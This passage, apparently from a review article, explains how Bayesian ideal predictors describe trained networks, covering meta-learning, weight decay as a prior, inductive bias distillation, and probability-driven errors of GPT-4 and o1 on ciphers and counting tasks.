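Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out such conditions for a statistical problem in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* They train a transformer to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, along with the uncertainty in each estimate, using simulated datasets labelled only with the true values. They prove that the posterior mean and covariance minimize the average loss, so training again targets the Bayesian answer, although the transformer contains no explicit posterior.

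Getting close to this target takes a large transformer and many simulated datasets. In the proof, the number of parameters grows with the square of the complexity of the simulated populations, and the number of simulated datasets has to grow at least as fast, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for most test populations rather than all of them, and only if they don't differ too much from the simulated ones. A guarantee for one particular population, covering any transformer with a nearly minimal loss, would require the number of simulated datasets to grow exponentially with complexity, because a low average loss is compatible with large errors in a few places. In tests on causal inference, regression and survival analysis, the transformer generally had the lowest estimation error of the methods compared, and took about 0.02 seconds per dataset.

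### Three heads in four tosses

The derivation concerns only a network's outputs, and very different procedures can produce the same outputs, as with the clerk's tally in the urn game. A richer example shows where such procedures differ. A mint makes bent coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, called its bias. Every bias between 0 and 1 is equally common. We toss one of these coins four times and get three heads and one tail. What is the chance that the next toss will be heads?

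There is now a hypothesis for every possible bias, and the prior is uniform. If the bias is b, the probability of the four tosses in the order we saw them is b³(1 − b). To get the posterior predictive, we average b over all the biases, weighting each by this likelihood:

[integral of b × b³(1 − b)] ÷ [integral of b³(1 − b)] = (1/5 − 1/6) ÷ (1/4 − 1/5) = (1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 2/3

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The same calculation for h heads in n tosses gives (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. Here it is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 2/3 again.

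The formula suggests a much simpler device, with one counter for heads and one for tails. Both counters start at 1 and go up by 1 when their side comes up. After our four tosses they stand at 4 and 2, and the device divides 4 by their total to get 2/3. It always gives the same answer as the full calculation, yet it stores no distribution over biases and does no integration.

A third device is a printed table that lists every possible sequence of up to four tosses with a probability next to each. It has 31 entries, and the one for our sequence is 2/3, so this device gives the answer without counting.

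All three have the same computational-level explanation. The answer is 2/3 rather than 3/4, the proportion of heads so far, because every bias was equally common to begin with and four tosses aren't enough to rule out the lower ones. This explanation applies to the table too, because whoever printed it needed those numbers for the predictions to be any good.

The devices behave differently when conditions change. The table has no entry for a fifth toss, and extending it to 20 tosses would take more than two million entries. The counters can continue indefinitely, and they adapt easily to some other priors. If the mint made mostly fair coins, we might start both counters at 10, and three heads and a tail would give 13/24, or about 0.54. But no starting values would suit a mint that makes only two kinds of coin, whereas the full calculation works for any prior. These differences belong to the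 algorithmic level, and we can't find them by testing the devices on short sequences from the original mint.

The same data could come from a source with no hidden bias. Suppose we start with a bag containing one ticket marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and repeatedly draw a ticket at random and return it with another of the same kind. After three heads and a tail, the bag holds four heads tickets and two tails tickets, so the chance of heads is 2/3. Sequences of draws have exactly the same probabilities as repeated tosses of a coin from the mint, so a network trained on either source would receive statistically identical data. We use the distribution over biases to work out the ideal prediction, but we can't assume that it corresponds to anything in the network, or even in the source.

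Trained networks can work rather like the counters. In meta-learning, a system is trained on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A common version uses many short tasks like our coin to train a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that the network's activity comes to track the sufficient statistics of the current task, and that with enough training its predictions are close to the Bayesian ones. Sufficient statistics are summaries that retain all the information in the data about the hypotheses. For a coin, they are the numbers of heads and tails.

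*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) concludes that a network trained in this way can replace the corresponding Bayesian model in a rational analysis. It can do so even when an exact Bayesian calculation would take too long, because training requires only examples from the source. This widens the range of problems that rational analysis can cover, but researchers can't directly measure how far a network is from an ideal they can't calculate.

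### How training habits act as priors

So far we have used the Bayesian ideal to describe a network whose weights are fixed, but it can also describe the process that sets them. The simplest case is a line through the origin, y = wx, where the slope w is the only weight. Suppose we have two data points, (1, 3) and (2, 6). Ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared error, gives a slope of 3.

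Ridge regression minimises the total squared error plus a penalty, λw², which discourages large weights. The solution is w = Σxy ÷ (Σx² + λ), or 15 ÷ (5 + λ) with our data. If λ is 1, the slope is 2.5. Statisticians use ridge regression because it often predicts new data better than least squares, and they can use it without thinking about priors.

Now suppose that a Bayesian believes before seeing any data that w comes from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance τ². She also believes that each y equals wx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of her posterior is

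−(total squared error) ÷ 2σ² − w² ÷ 2τ²

If we multiply this by −2σ², we get the total squared error plus (σ²/τ²)w², which is what ridge regression minimises when λ = σ²/τ². So the ridge slope is at the peak of her posterior. The posterior is a bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. The two methods therefore give the same slope and the same prediction at any new x, although only the Bayesian method represents uncertainty about w. It also explains why λ should be large if the data are noisy and small if large slopes are common.

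Engineers often train neural networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Under plain gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, weight decay is equivalent to adding a ridge penalty. The weights of a linear model trained this way therefore end up at the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, even if the model's designer only wanted better test results.

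The correspondence is looser in a deep network. Weight decay still acts like a Gaussian prior on the weights, but training finds at most one probable set of weights, whereas the Bayesian ideal averages the predictions of all possible sets. It is also hard to tell what a preference for small weights implies about a deep network's predictions.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Suppose we start the slope at 0 and choose a step size that moves it halfway to 3 each time. After one step it is 1.5, which is the ridge answer for λ = 5. After two steps it is 2.25, which is the ridge answer for λ = 5/3. Fewer steps are equivalent to a stronger prior, and the prior is centred on the starting point. If we start at 4 instead, one step takes us to 3.5, which is the ridge answer for λ = 5 when the penalty is on distance from 4 rather than from 0.

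*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to interpret model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method for finding good starting weights. For each of many tasks, MAML trains a copy of the network for a few steps, tests the copy on fresh examples of that task, and then adjusts the original starting weights so that the next copy would do better. If the tasks were to fit lines with slopes near 4, the starting slope would move towards 4.

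Grant and colleagues show that this is a form of hierarchical Bayesian inference, in which the weights for each task come from a shared prior and the learner estimates that prior from all the tasks. For linear regression with squared error, the few training steps on each task lead exactly to the peak of a posterior under a Gaussian prior. For a deep network, the starting weights and early stopping still act together as a prior, but it is implicit, and the result doesn't specify which predictions that prior favours.

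### Grammars and programs

Bell curves over weights are very different from the priors that cognitive scientists care about most. Their Bayesian models often contain grammars, computer programs or diagrams of cause and effect, while a network has only continuous weights and activations. This leads to the objection that a Bayesian model and a network cannot both be correct models of the mind.

Griffiths and his colleagues reply that this would be a serious problem if the grammar were a claim about the algorithmic level. They treat the grammar as a way to specify an inductive bias, just as a distribution over a coin's possible biases is a way to work out that the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads. The important question for them is whether a network can have that inductive bias.

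McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network such a bias. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" defines the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Yang and Piantadosi had already built a Bayesian learner that could often infer such a rule from ten or fewer strings, while ordinary neural networks need many more. The learner's prior favours short rules, so after a, aa and aaa it infers "any number of a's" rather than "one, two or three a's".

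McCoy and Griffiths first defined a prior that builds languages at random from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them or repeating one, so languages with short definitions are the most common. They then drew 25,000 languages from the prior and used MAML to find starting weights that let a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, learn any of them quickly. They call this procedure inductive bias distillation. The network receives only strings from the languages, not the rules that generated them.

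They tested the distilled network on 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used to test their Bayesian learner, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings for each. A network scored well if its 25 most likely strings belonged to the language and it could produce the language's own 25 most likely strings. The distilled network did almost as well as the Bayesian learner from the same number of examples. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples to reach a given score. The distilled network was also faster than the Bayesian learner, taking at most five minutes per language, compared with between one minute and seven days.

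However, the network and the Bayesian learner had different priors. In the 2023 preprint, McCoy and Griffiths report that they drew 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior and found that 94.4% contained only one string, which would have taught a network very little. They therefore chose different basic operations. The Bayesian learner did worse with these operations, so they compared the network with the learner's original version. The experiment shows that the two systems need about the same number of examples, but it doesn't compare a network with the ideal solution for the network's own prior.

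McCoy and Griffiths also tested whether the network had acquired the particular bias they intended. They repeated the distillation with a prior that lacked recursion, their term for the operation that repeats a piece of a string. The new network did much worse on eight languages that require recursion. They also tried removing an operation that keeps two parts of a string in step. On another eight languages that require both operations, removing either one hurt performance. How easily the network learned a language therefore depended on what was in the prior.

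The bias carried over to English less predictably. McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. With all of this data, the benefit was tiny: the distilled network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. The benefit was larger for small networks with little data. In the preprint, distillation lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a network trained on one thirty-second of the text. The distilled network was also better at handling nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

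The distilled network also showed more priming, meaning that it predicted a sentence better after an identical one. McCoy and Griffiths had expected this because they thought the operation for synchronizing parts would encourage repetition. But networks distilled without that operation showed just as much priming, so the explanation was wrong. They conclude that distillation reliably transfers a bias for tasks like those in meta-training, but that its effects on other tasks are harder to predict.

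### Did the network acquire a prior or a counter?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, suggest instead that the network succeeds because meta-training builds useful mechanisms, such as a counter, into its starting weights, and the network can then use these to learn new languages. On their account, a preference for simple languages does not contribute to the network's success.

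To separate the explanations, they meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, sometimes drawing mostly simple languages and sometimes mostly complex ones. If a network takes on the prior behind its training languages, a prior for complexity should worsen generalisation, but networks could do just as well without a simplicity prior in the meta-training data. They also meta-trained networks on a single language. A prior concentrated on one language should make any other very hard to learn, yet some of these networks improved as much as those trained on all 5,000, provided that the language required a useful mechanism. When they replaced the LSTM with a recurrent network that is worse at counting, the benefits disappeared.

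Goodale and colleagues reassigned the symbols at random in each round of training, so the network was trained on many versions of the same pattern. This makes the single-language result a little less striking than it sounds, but the network still saw only one underlying pattern, while the prior that McCoy and Griffiths describe covers thousands of patterns.

Marr's levels resolve part of this disagreement. A counter is an algorithmic-level explanation and a prior is a computational-level one, so a network could have a bias towards certain languages *because* it has a counter. McCoy and Griffiths's experiments with missing operations are consistent with both accounts, since a network that never encounters recursive languages would benefit less from developing a counter. But the levels don't resolve the conflict over simplicity. If networks learn equally well whether the meta-training languages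 are mostly simple or mostly complex, the simplicity prior doesn't explain why they learn well.

Yang and Piantadosi's learner also behaves differently from the network. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues object that MAML changes only where learning starts. A Bayesian prior, as they use the term, is part of what the learner optimises, so it keeps constraining the learner however long learning lasts. McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on each new language for at most 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained it for 55 passes, it overfitted on all 56 languages, most visibly where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

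A defender could answer that early stopping is part of the prior, as in the slope example. But Grant and colleagues proved an exact match only for linear regression, and their result doesn't imply that an LSTM stopped after a fixed number of passes will have the prior that McCoy and Griffiths wrote down. For explaining behaviour, it matters much less whether the prior appears in the loss or in the starting weights than whether the network generalises as the Bayesian learner does.

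Well and colleagues tested this with a language whose strings have some number of A's followed by the same number of B's, such as AABB or AAABBB. They trained the network the way McCoy and Griffiths had, then checked whether it ended each string in the right place, with up to 1,000 A's.

| Training strings | Most A's in a training string | Score on the 25 likeliest strings | Most A's with a correct ending |
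|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's learner infers the rule from 1,000 strings and would get every length right. The network trained on 1,000 strings has the same perfect score but makes errors on strings with more than 38 A's. A training string has a one-in-three chance of ending at each step, so only about one in five million has more than 38 A's. Errors on these strings add almost nothing to the average loss, so the derivation gives us no reason to expect ideal predictions there.

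The first row of the table is the most surprising, because the network trained on only ten strings, with no more than four A's each, but could correctly end strings with as many as 51. It can't have learned to count that far from those ten strings, so the ability must have come mainly from its starting weights, as Goodale and colleagues would expect. Training on more strings improved its score on the common ones but didn't help it count any higher.

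## What does the ideal predict about how large language models behave?

A language model trained to predict the next token should be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if only one answer can be right.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on five models and 11 simple tasks in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The "embers" are the traces that autoregression (next-token prediction) leaves in models that people now use for other purposes.

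### Why improbable answers should go wrong more often

One of the tasks is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". People on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of

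P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second, the prior, is how probable the answer is as text. Only one answer fits a rot-13 message, so the likelihood should be zero for all the others and the prior shouldn't matter. But a trained network is unlikely to have learned the cipher perfectly. If it gives some wrong answers a likelihood slightly above zero, a wrong answer with a high prior can score higher than the right one.

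Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The last word might be 1,000 times as likely to be "own" as "owl", judging by the rest of the sentence. Suppose also that the network has learned rot-13 imperfectly, so the letters "bjy" are 95 times as probable if the word is "owl" as if it is "own". The prior then outweighs the evidence by 1,000 to 95, and the right answer has only about a 9% chance. With more training on the cipher, the evidence might favour "owl" by 9,500 to 1, raising that chance to about 90%. If the message had ended in "own", the prior and the evidence would have agreed, and even the network with less training would almost certainly have been right.

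GPT-4 did make this mistake. The sentence about the owl is a test item in the preprint *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), and GPT-4 decoded its last word as "own".

The analysis also predicts that models will do worse at rare tasks than at common ones of equal difficulty. A network sees fewer examples of a rare task in training, so its likelihoods are less accurate and the prior has more influence. Improbable inputs should hurt performance less often, because a network that has learned a task can usually apply it to new inputs. They should hurt it when the network can't work out the answer and must already have seen it, as with a public figure's date of birth. In the experiments, as predicted, the probability of the input had a large effect on recalling birthdays and little or no effect on most other tasks.

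The prediction of errors here comes from combining the ideal solution with an assumption about how the network falls short of it, namely that its likelihoods are noisy. The ideal alone predicts no errors, since an ideal decoder would get every message right. McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level, so they don't claim that the network computes a likelihood and a prior.

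### What GPT-4 got wrong

For the sentence tasks, McCoy and colleagues took 100 probable sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. They replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones to make less probable sentences, then shuffled the words in these new sentences to make very improbable ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The cipher prompt stated the shift and included a worked example.

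The table gives the accuracy of a 2023 version of GPT-4 that answered without reasoning step by step, so the figures don't show how often current models fail. The letter-counting figures come from Ku and colleagues, and the others come from the two versions of the study.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (when the answer was 30) | 17% (when it was 29) |
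| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The counting result is striking because counting to 29 can't be harder than counting to 30. There were 30 lists of each length, so the percentages correspond to about 29 right answers for length 30 and 5 for length 29. One pair of numbers could be a fluke, so the preprint also takes every number up to 100 that is much more common in text than its neighbours and compares it with the two numbers on each side. The average size of the numbers is the same in both groups, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate on the common ones. In a separate test of counting words, GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with how common the number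 was and 0.70 with how large it was. Accuracy followed frequency more closely than size for all of the five models except Llama 3.

The Bayesian analysis also predicts which wrong answers a model should give. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their probable sentences to a similar but unlikely word, then encoded the result in rot-13. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likelier word more often than they decoded the message correctly. For example, GPT-4 decoded names that "were chanted for security reasons" as names that "were changed", and a need to collaborate with "otters" as a need to collaborate with "others". If the models were simply bad at the cipher, we would not expect their errors to favor the likelier word.

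If a network knows almost nothing about a task, every answer fits the input about equally well, so its output depends only on the prior. When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers with a shift of 10, which is rare in text, it sometimes produced famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Other errors fit the Bayesian account less well. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so the general probability of the output can't explain the mistake. McCoy and colleagues suggest that words such as "cipher" and "decode" in the instructions made related words more likely in the answer. The Bayesian account could accommodate this by using a prior over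 text that follows a request about ciphers. But nobody measured that prior in advance, so it would explain the error only after the fact.

The differences were even larger for rare tasks. GPT-4 decoded 82% of Caesar-cipher messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in a large sample of web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 is a common calculation because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 did it correctly in 33% of cases. It never correctly multiplied by 7/5 and added 31.

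GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting into alphabetical order and 32% when sorting into reverse alphabetical order. Alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often in web text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

Frequency doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues think that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents than the web sample. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method than GPT-4, although its accuracy still peaked at 13.

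These results don't show that next-token prediction is the only possible cause. McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models the probabilities of text would probably favour probable answers, and that any statistical learner would probably do better at common tasks.

### How much of the effect remains in reasoning models?

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a chain of thought before answering. This training departs from pure next-token prediction, so it might remove the embers. McCoy, Yao and some of the same colleagues tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) by repeating part of the study on o1-preview, an early version of o1.

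Output probability still affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both the least and most probable sentences, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38. o1 was also less accurate when the answer was improbable in translating Pig Latin, reversing words and swapping articles.

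The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1, which did about equally well at the common and rare versions of each task on the original tests. But its scores were so high that a difference might not have shown, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the sentences to be decoded were less probable, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

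The length of the chain of thought provides another measure of difficulty, as it did in visual search. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed the number of tokens used, and o1 tended to use more when the answer was improbable in all four tasks. It also used far more tokens to make acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it scored 99.9% and 100%, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the two tasks were equally easy. But o1's token use was almost the same for the common and rare versions of three other tasks.

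McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter when o1 writes its chain of thought, because a model that generates text one token at a time tends towards probable text. They suggest it could also enter when o1 chooses between possible chains, because o1 might favour a chain whose conclusion looks plausible. These are different algorithms with much the same effect on accuracy, and we can't tell them apart from token counts without seeing the hidden text.

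A test of GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, shows more directly how similar errors can have different causes. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked it to encode and decode 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words.

| GPT-4o's task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
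| Encoding | English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. This explains encoding with a shift of 3 well, because the output is gibberish and a preference for ordinary English wouldn't help. It explains decoding with shifts of 6 and 9 less well, because words coded with those shifts are rare in text and GPT-4o showed no sign of having memorised them when encoding. A bias towards probable outputs explains the decoding gap better. GPT-4o also wrote out the letter substitutions when decoding but not when encoding, which may explain some of the difference between the two tasks.

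The Bayesian analysis suggests that the effect would disappear once a model's evidence for the right answer is too strong for any realistic prior to outweigh. Step-by-step reasoning can strengthen the evidence, and McCoy and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers without removing the effects of probability. A model that writes and runs a short program should be affected even less, because the program shifts letters in the same way whatever they spell. Models have improved a lot since o1-preview, so we can't infer from its results how large the effect is today. On tasks that a model always gets right, any remaining effect would have to show up as extra reasoning.

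### Working out a prior from predictions

In the experiments so far, the researchers measured how common an answer was and predicted the model's accuracy from that. We can also infer a prior from a model's answers, as we did with the urns. Griffiths and his colleagues did this with GPT-4, using a task that Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had given to people in 2006. For example, they told GPT-4 that a cake had been in the oven for 30 minutes and asked it to predict the total baking time. They asked for an intuitive answer without complicated calculations.

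Call the time so far t and the total time T. If we are equally likely to look into the oven at any moment of the baking, the likelihood of seeing t is 1/T for any T longer than t, and zero for any shorter T. Very long baking times are therefore less likely to produce this particular t. The prior describes how common each total is. One candidate is an Erlang distribution, which rises to a single peak and then tails off:

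P(T) is proportional to T × e^(−T/β)

Here β is a number that sets the timescale, and the peak is at T = β. When we multiply the prior by the likelihood, the T and the 1/T cancel. The posterior is therefore proportional to e^(−T/β) for totals longer than t, and the probability that the total exceeds some value t* is

P(T > t* | t) = e^(−(t* − t)/β)

Griffiths and his colleagues assumed that GPT-4 reports the posterior median, the value that the total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Setting the probability to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

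t* = t + β log 2

where log is the natural logarithm. So with this prior, the best prediction always adds the same amount to the time so far. The value of β that best fitted GPT-4's answers for cakes was 18.09, which makes the amount about 12.5 minutes. A cake that has baked for 30 minutes should take about 42.5 minutes in total, and one that has baked for 60 should take about 72.5.

With a power-law prior, where P(T) is proportional to T^(−γ), the best prediction is t* = 2^(1/γ)t, which multiplies the amount so far instead of adding to it. This prior, with γ = 1.2, fitted GPT-4's predictions for films' box-office takings. For a film that has taken $40 million so far, the predicted total is about $71 million. For human lifespans, the best fit was a bell curve with a mean of 78.9 years and a standard deviation of 9.46. With that prior, the predicted lifespan is about 78 years for a person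 aged 20 or 40, but between 93 and 94 for a person aged 90.

The fit for cakes is informative because a single number, β, has to fit GPT-4's answers for every baking time from 10 to 70 minutes. If GPT-4 had added 5 minutes to short times and 40 to long ones, no Erlang prior would have matched its answers. The three patterns also make sense, since lifespans cluster around a typical value and a few films earn far more than most.

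However, the prior we infer depends on how we think GPT-4 turns its posterior into an answer. If it reports the mean instead of the median, the formula becomes t* = t + β. The same answers would then imply a β of about 12.5, and the average baking time under the prior would be 25 minutes rather than 36. We can't determine from the predictions whether GPT-4 reports the mean or the median. The method also considers only three families of prior, so it selects the best of those three even if the true prior has a different shape.

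GPT-4 could answer every cake question by adding 12 or 13 minutes to the time given, without representing a distribution of baking times. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the 2006 experiment.

### Iterated in-context learning

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a second method from iterated learning, a procedure psychologists had used to sample people's priors. The method doesn't require the researcher to choose a family of priors. A learner sees some data and guesses what produced them. The researcher generates new data from the guess and shows them to the next learner, and so on. With a language model, each learner is the model given a fresh prompt containing the latest data, so all the learning happens in context.

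The urns show why this works. Suppose a model behaves as if urn A has a prior probability of 0.8, and names an urn by sampling from its posterior. We show it one ball, it names an urn, and we draw the next ball from that urn. The posterior probability of urn A is 0.6 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.92, after a red ball and 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57, after a blue one. So after a blue ball, the model names urn A about 57% of the time.

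If the chain starts with urn B, the chance that the model names urn A is 0.66 in the first round, 0.78 in the second and 0.80 in the third. It then hardly changes, because when the chance is 0.8, the next ball is red 65% of the time, and the chance of naming urn A in the next round is 0.65 × (0.6 ÷ 0.65) + 0.35 × (0.2 ÷ 0.35), which is also 0.8. The starting urn no longer affects the answers, so the proportion naming each urn reveals the prior.

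The result holds only if the model samples its answers. If it always names the more probable urn, it will name urn A after either colour, and the chain will give an estimated prior of 1 rather than 0.8. Researchers can usually adjust how randomly a language model chooses its words, so the same network could appear to have different priors at different settings. The proof also assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule, which is part of what we might want to test.

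According to Ku and colleagues, Zhu and Griffiths used the method to explore language models' priors about causal relationships, probability distributions, and speculative events such as the development of superhuman AI. We can compare a prior about cakes with real cakes, but we have no past cases of superhuman AI to compare with. A prior about such an event describes the model's assumptions, probably absorbed from human writing, and isn't independent evidence about when the event will happen.

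### When no prior fits

Some answers are inconsistent with every prior. GPT-4's probability judgements, which we have already seen break the rules of probability, are an example. In another study from 2024, Zhu and Griffiths combined its judgements about logically related events in identities such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

GPT-4's results were systematically off. Random noise would have averaged out, so GPT-4 must have had some consistent bias.

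Giving rain and no rain a total probability of 1.1 is a more serious departure from the Bayesian ideal than having a strange prior. Reading "owl" as "own" is a reasonable mistake for a system with imperfect information about the cipher, but no coherent set of beliefs allows a total of 1.1. GPT-4's answers therefore can't all have come from a single probability distribution.

The pattern of violations can narrow down the cause. One judge might pull every probability towards a half by reporting 0.1 plus 0.8 times the true value. This judge's answers for rain and no rain always add up to 1. But if rain with wind has a probability of 0.3 and rain without wind 0.2, the judge reports 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 0.6, but reports 0.5 for rain overall. Another judge might add 0.05 to the probability of whatever event the question mentions, so the answers for rain and no rain would add up to 1.1.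 Both judges are incoherent, but testing several identities would tell them apart.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked for the same judgement repeatedly. The answers varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1, forming an upside-down U. People's judgements show the same pattern. The judge may be imagining a few cases and counting how many include the event. If the judge imagines ten cases and the event has probability p, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p) ÷ 10, which is greatest when p is a half. But the shape is weak evidence for this mechanism. Answers between 0 and 1 that average 0.02 can't vary much, because almost all of them must be close to 0. So any judge whose answers vary noticeably in the middle of the scale will tend to produce a similar curve.

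Another possible explanation for the resemblance to people is that GPT-4 imitates their written judgements, without estimating probabilities the way they do. Its training rewarded it for predicting what people write, and if people's written judgements are incoherent, a perfect predictor of text would reproduce the incoherence. The same answers could then depart from the ideal for judging probabilities while matching the ideal for predicting text. Researchers could test this explanation by asking about events that people rarely discuss, where a model would have few human judgements to imitate.

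But imitation can't fully explain how language models behave. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models chose between gambles. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the models almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities completely. When the researchers asked the models to predict what people would choose, they predicted much more rational choices than people actually make. A model that had only learned to imitate people should have predicted their choices more accurately.

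The experiment also shows that a model can fail at a task without lacking the ability to do it. Models that didn't use the probabilities when they answered quickly could use them when they reasoned step by step. We therefore need to test a model under different conditions to find out what it can do.

Like people, language models are more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible, although validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. As in the cipher results, the plausibility of an answer affects a problem where it should be irrelevant. A Bayesian would expect this error from a reasoner that is unsure whether the conclusion follows, but a model that ignored the logic and judged only the conclusion would make it too. We could tell the two apart by making the logic easier while keeping the conclusions the same. The bias should shrink if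 the model is unsure about the logic, but not if it ignores the logic.

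## How do Bayesian predictors explain when a transformer memorises and when it generalises?

Nobody can write down the ideal prediction for all human text, so researchers can only estimate the prior behind a large language model. For a small transformer trained on artificial tasks, they can calculate the ideal prediction exactly once they decide whether the prior should cover only the tasks in the training set or every task of the same kind.

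### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that a language model adapts to the examples in a prompt by inferring what kind of document it is reading. They treat each training document as generated by a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which determines what tends to follow what. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it can infer the concept from the early sentences. The same ability helps it complete the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", because biographies often give a nationality after a name.

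The ideal answer is the posterior predictive, as in the urn game, with concepts in place of urns. But prompts don't look like documents. A real biography goes on from "German" to an occupation, not to another person's name, so the joins between examples are improbable and could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still reaches the best possible prediction with enough examples, provided each example gives more evidence for the right concept than a join can give against it. Suppose an example is 20 times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each join favours the rival by at most 4 to 1. Each example then multiplies the odds on the right concept by at least 5, so three examples multiply them by at least 125. If a join could favour the rival by 30 to 1, the guarantee would no longer hold. Longer examples help because they provide more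 evidence per join.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, and that the prompt's concept also generated some of the training documents. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five concepts and trained transformers and LSTMs on them. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and the length of each example. When all the training documents came from one concept, extra examples didn't help. A transformer trained on all five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones, as we would expect if its prior gave the new concepts no probability.

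### Solving tasks from outside the training set

That failure suggests that in-context learning can only retrieve tasks from training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception. Each task is a list of eight weights. An input is a list of eight random numbers, and its target is the weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The transformer receives up to 16 inputs with their targets, all from the same task, and predicts each target from its input and the pairs before it.

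Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise, so they could vary the number of tasks separately from the amount of training.

The loss is the squared error, so the ideal prediction is a posterior mean, and there are two candidates for it. If the prior covers only the training tasks, the ideal averages their weights, counting each task in proportion to

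e^(−(total squared error of the task on the examples so far) ÷ 2σ²)

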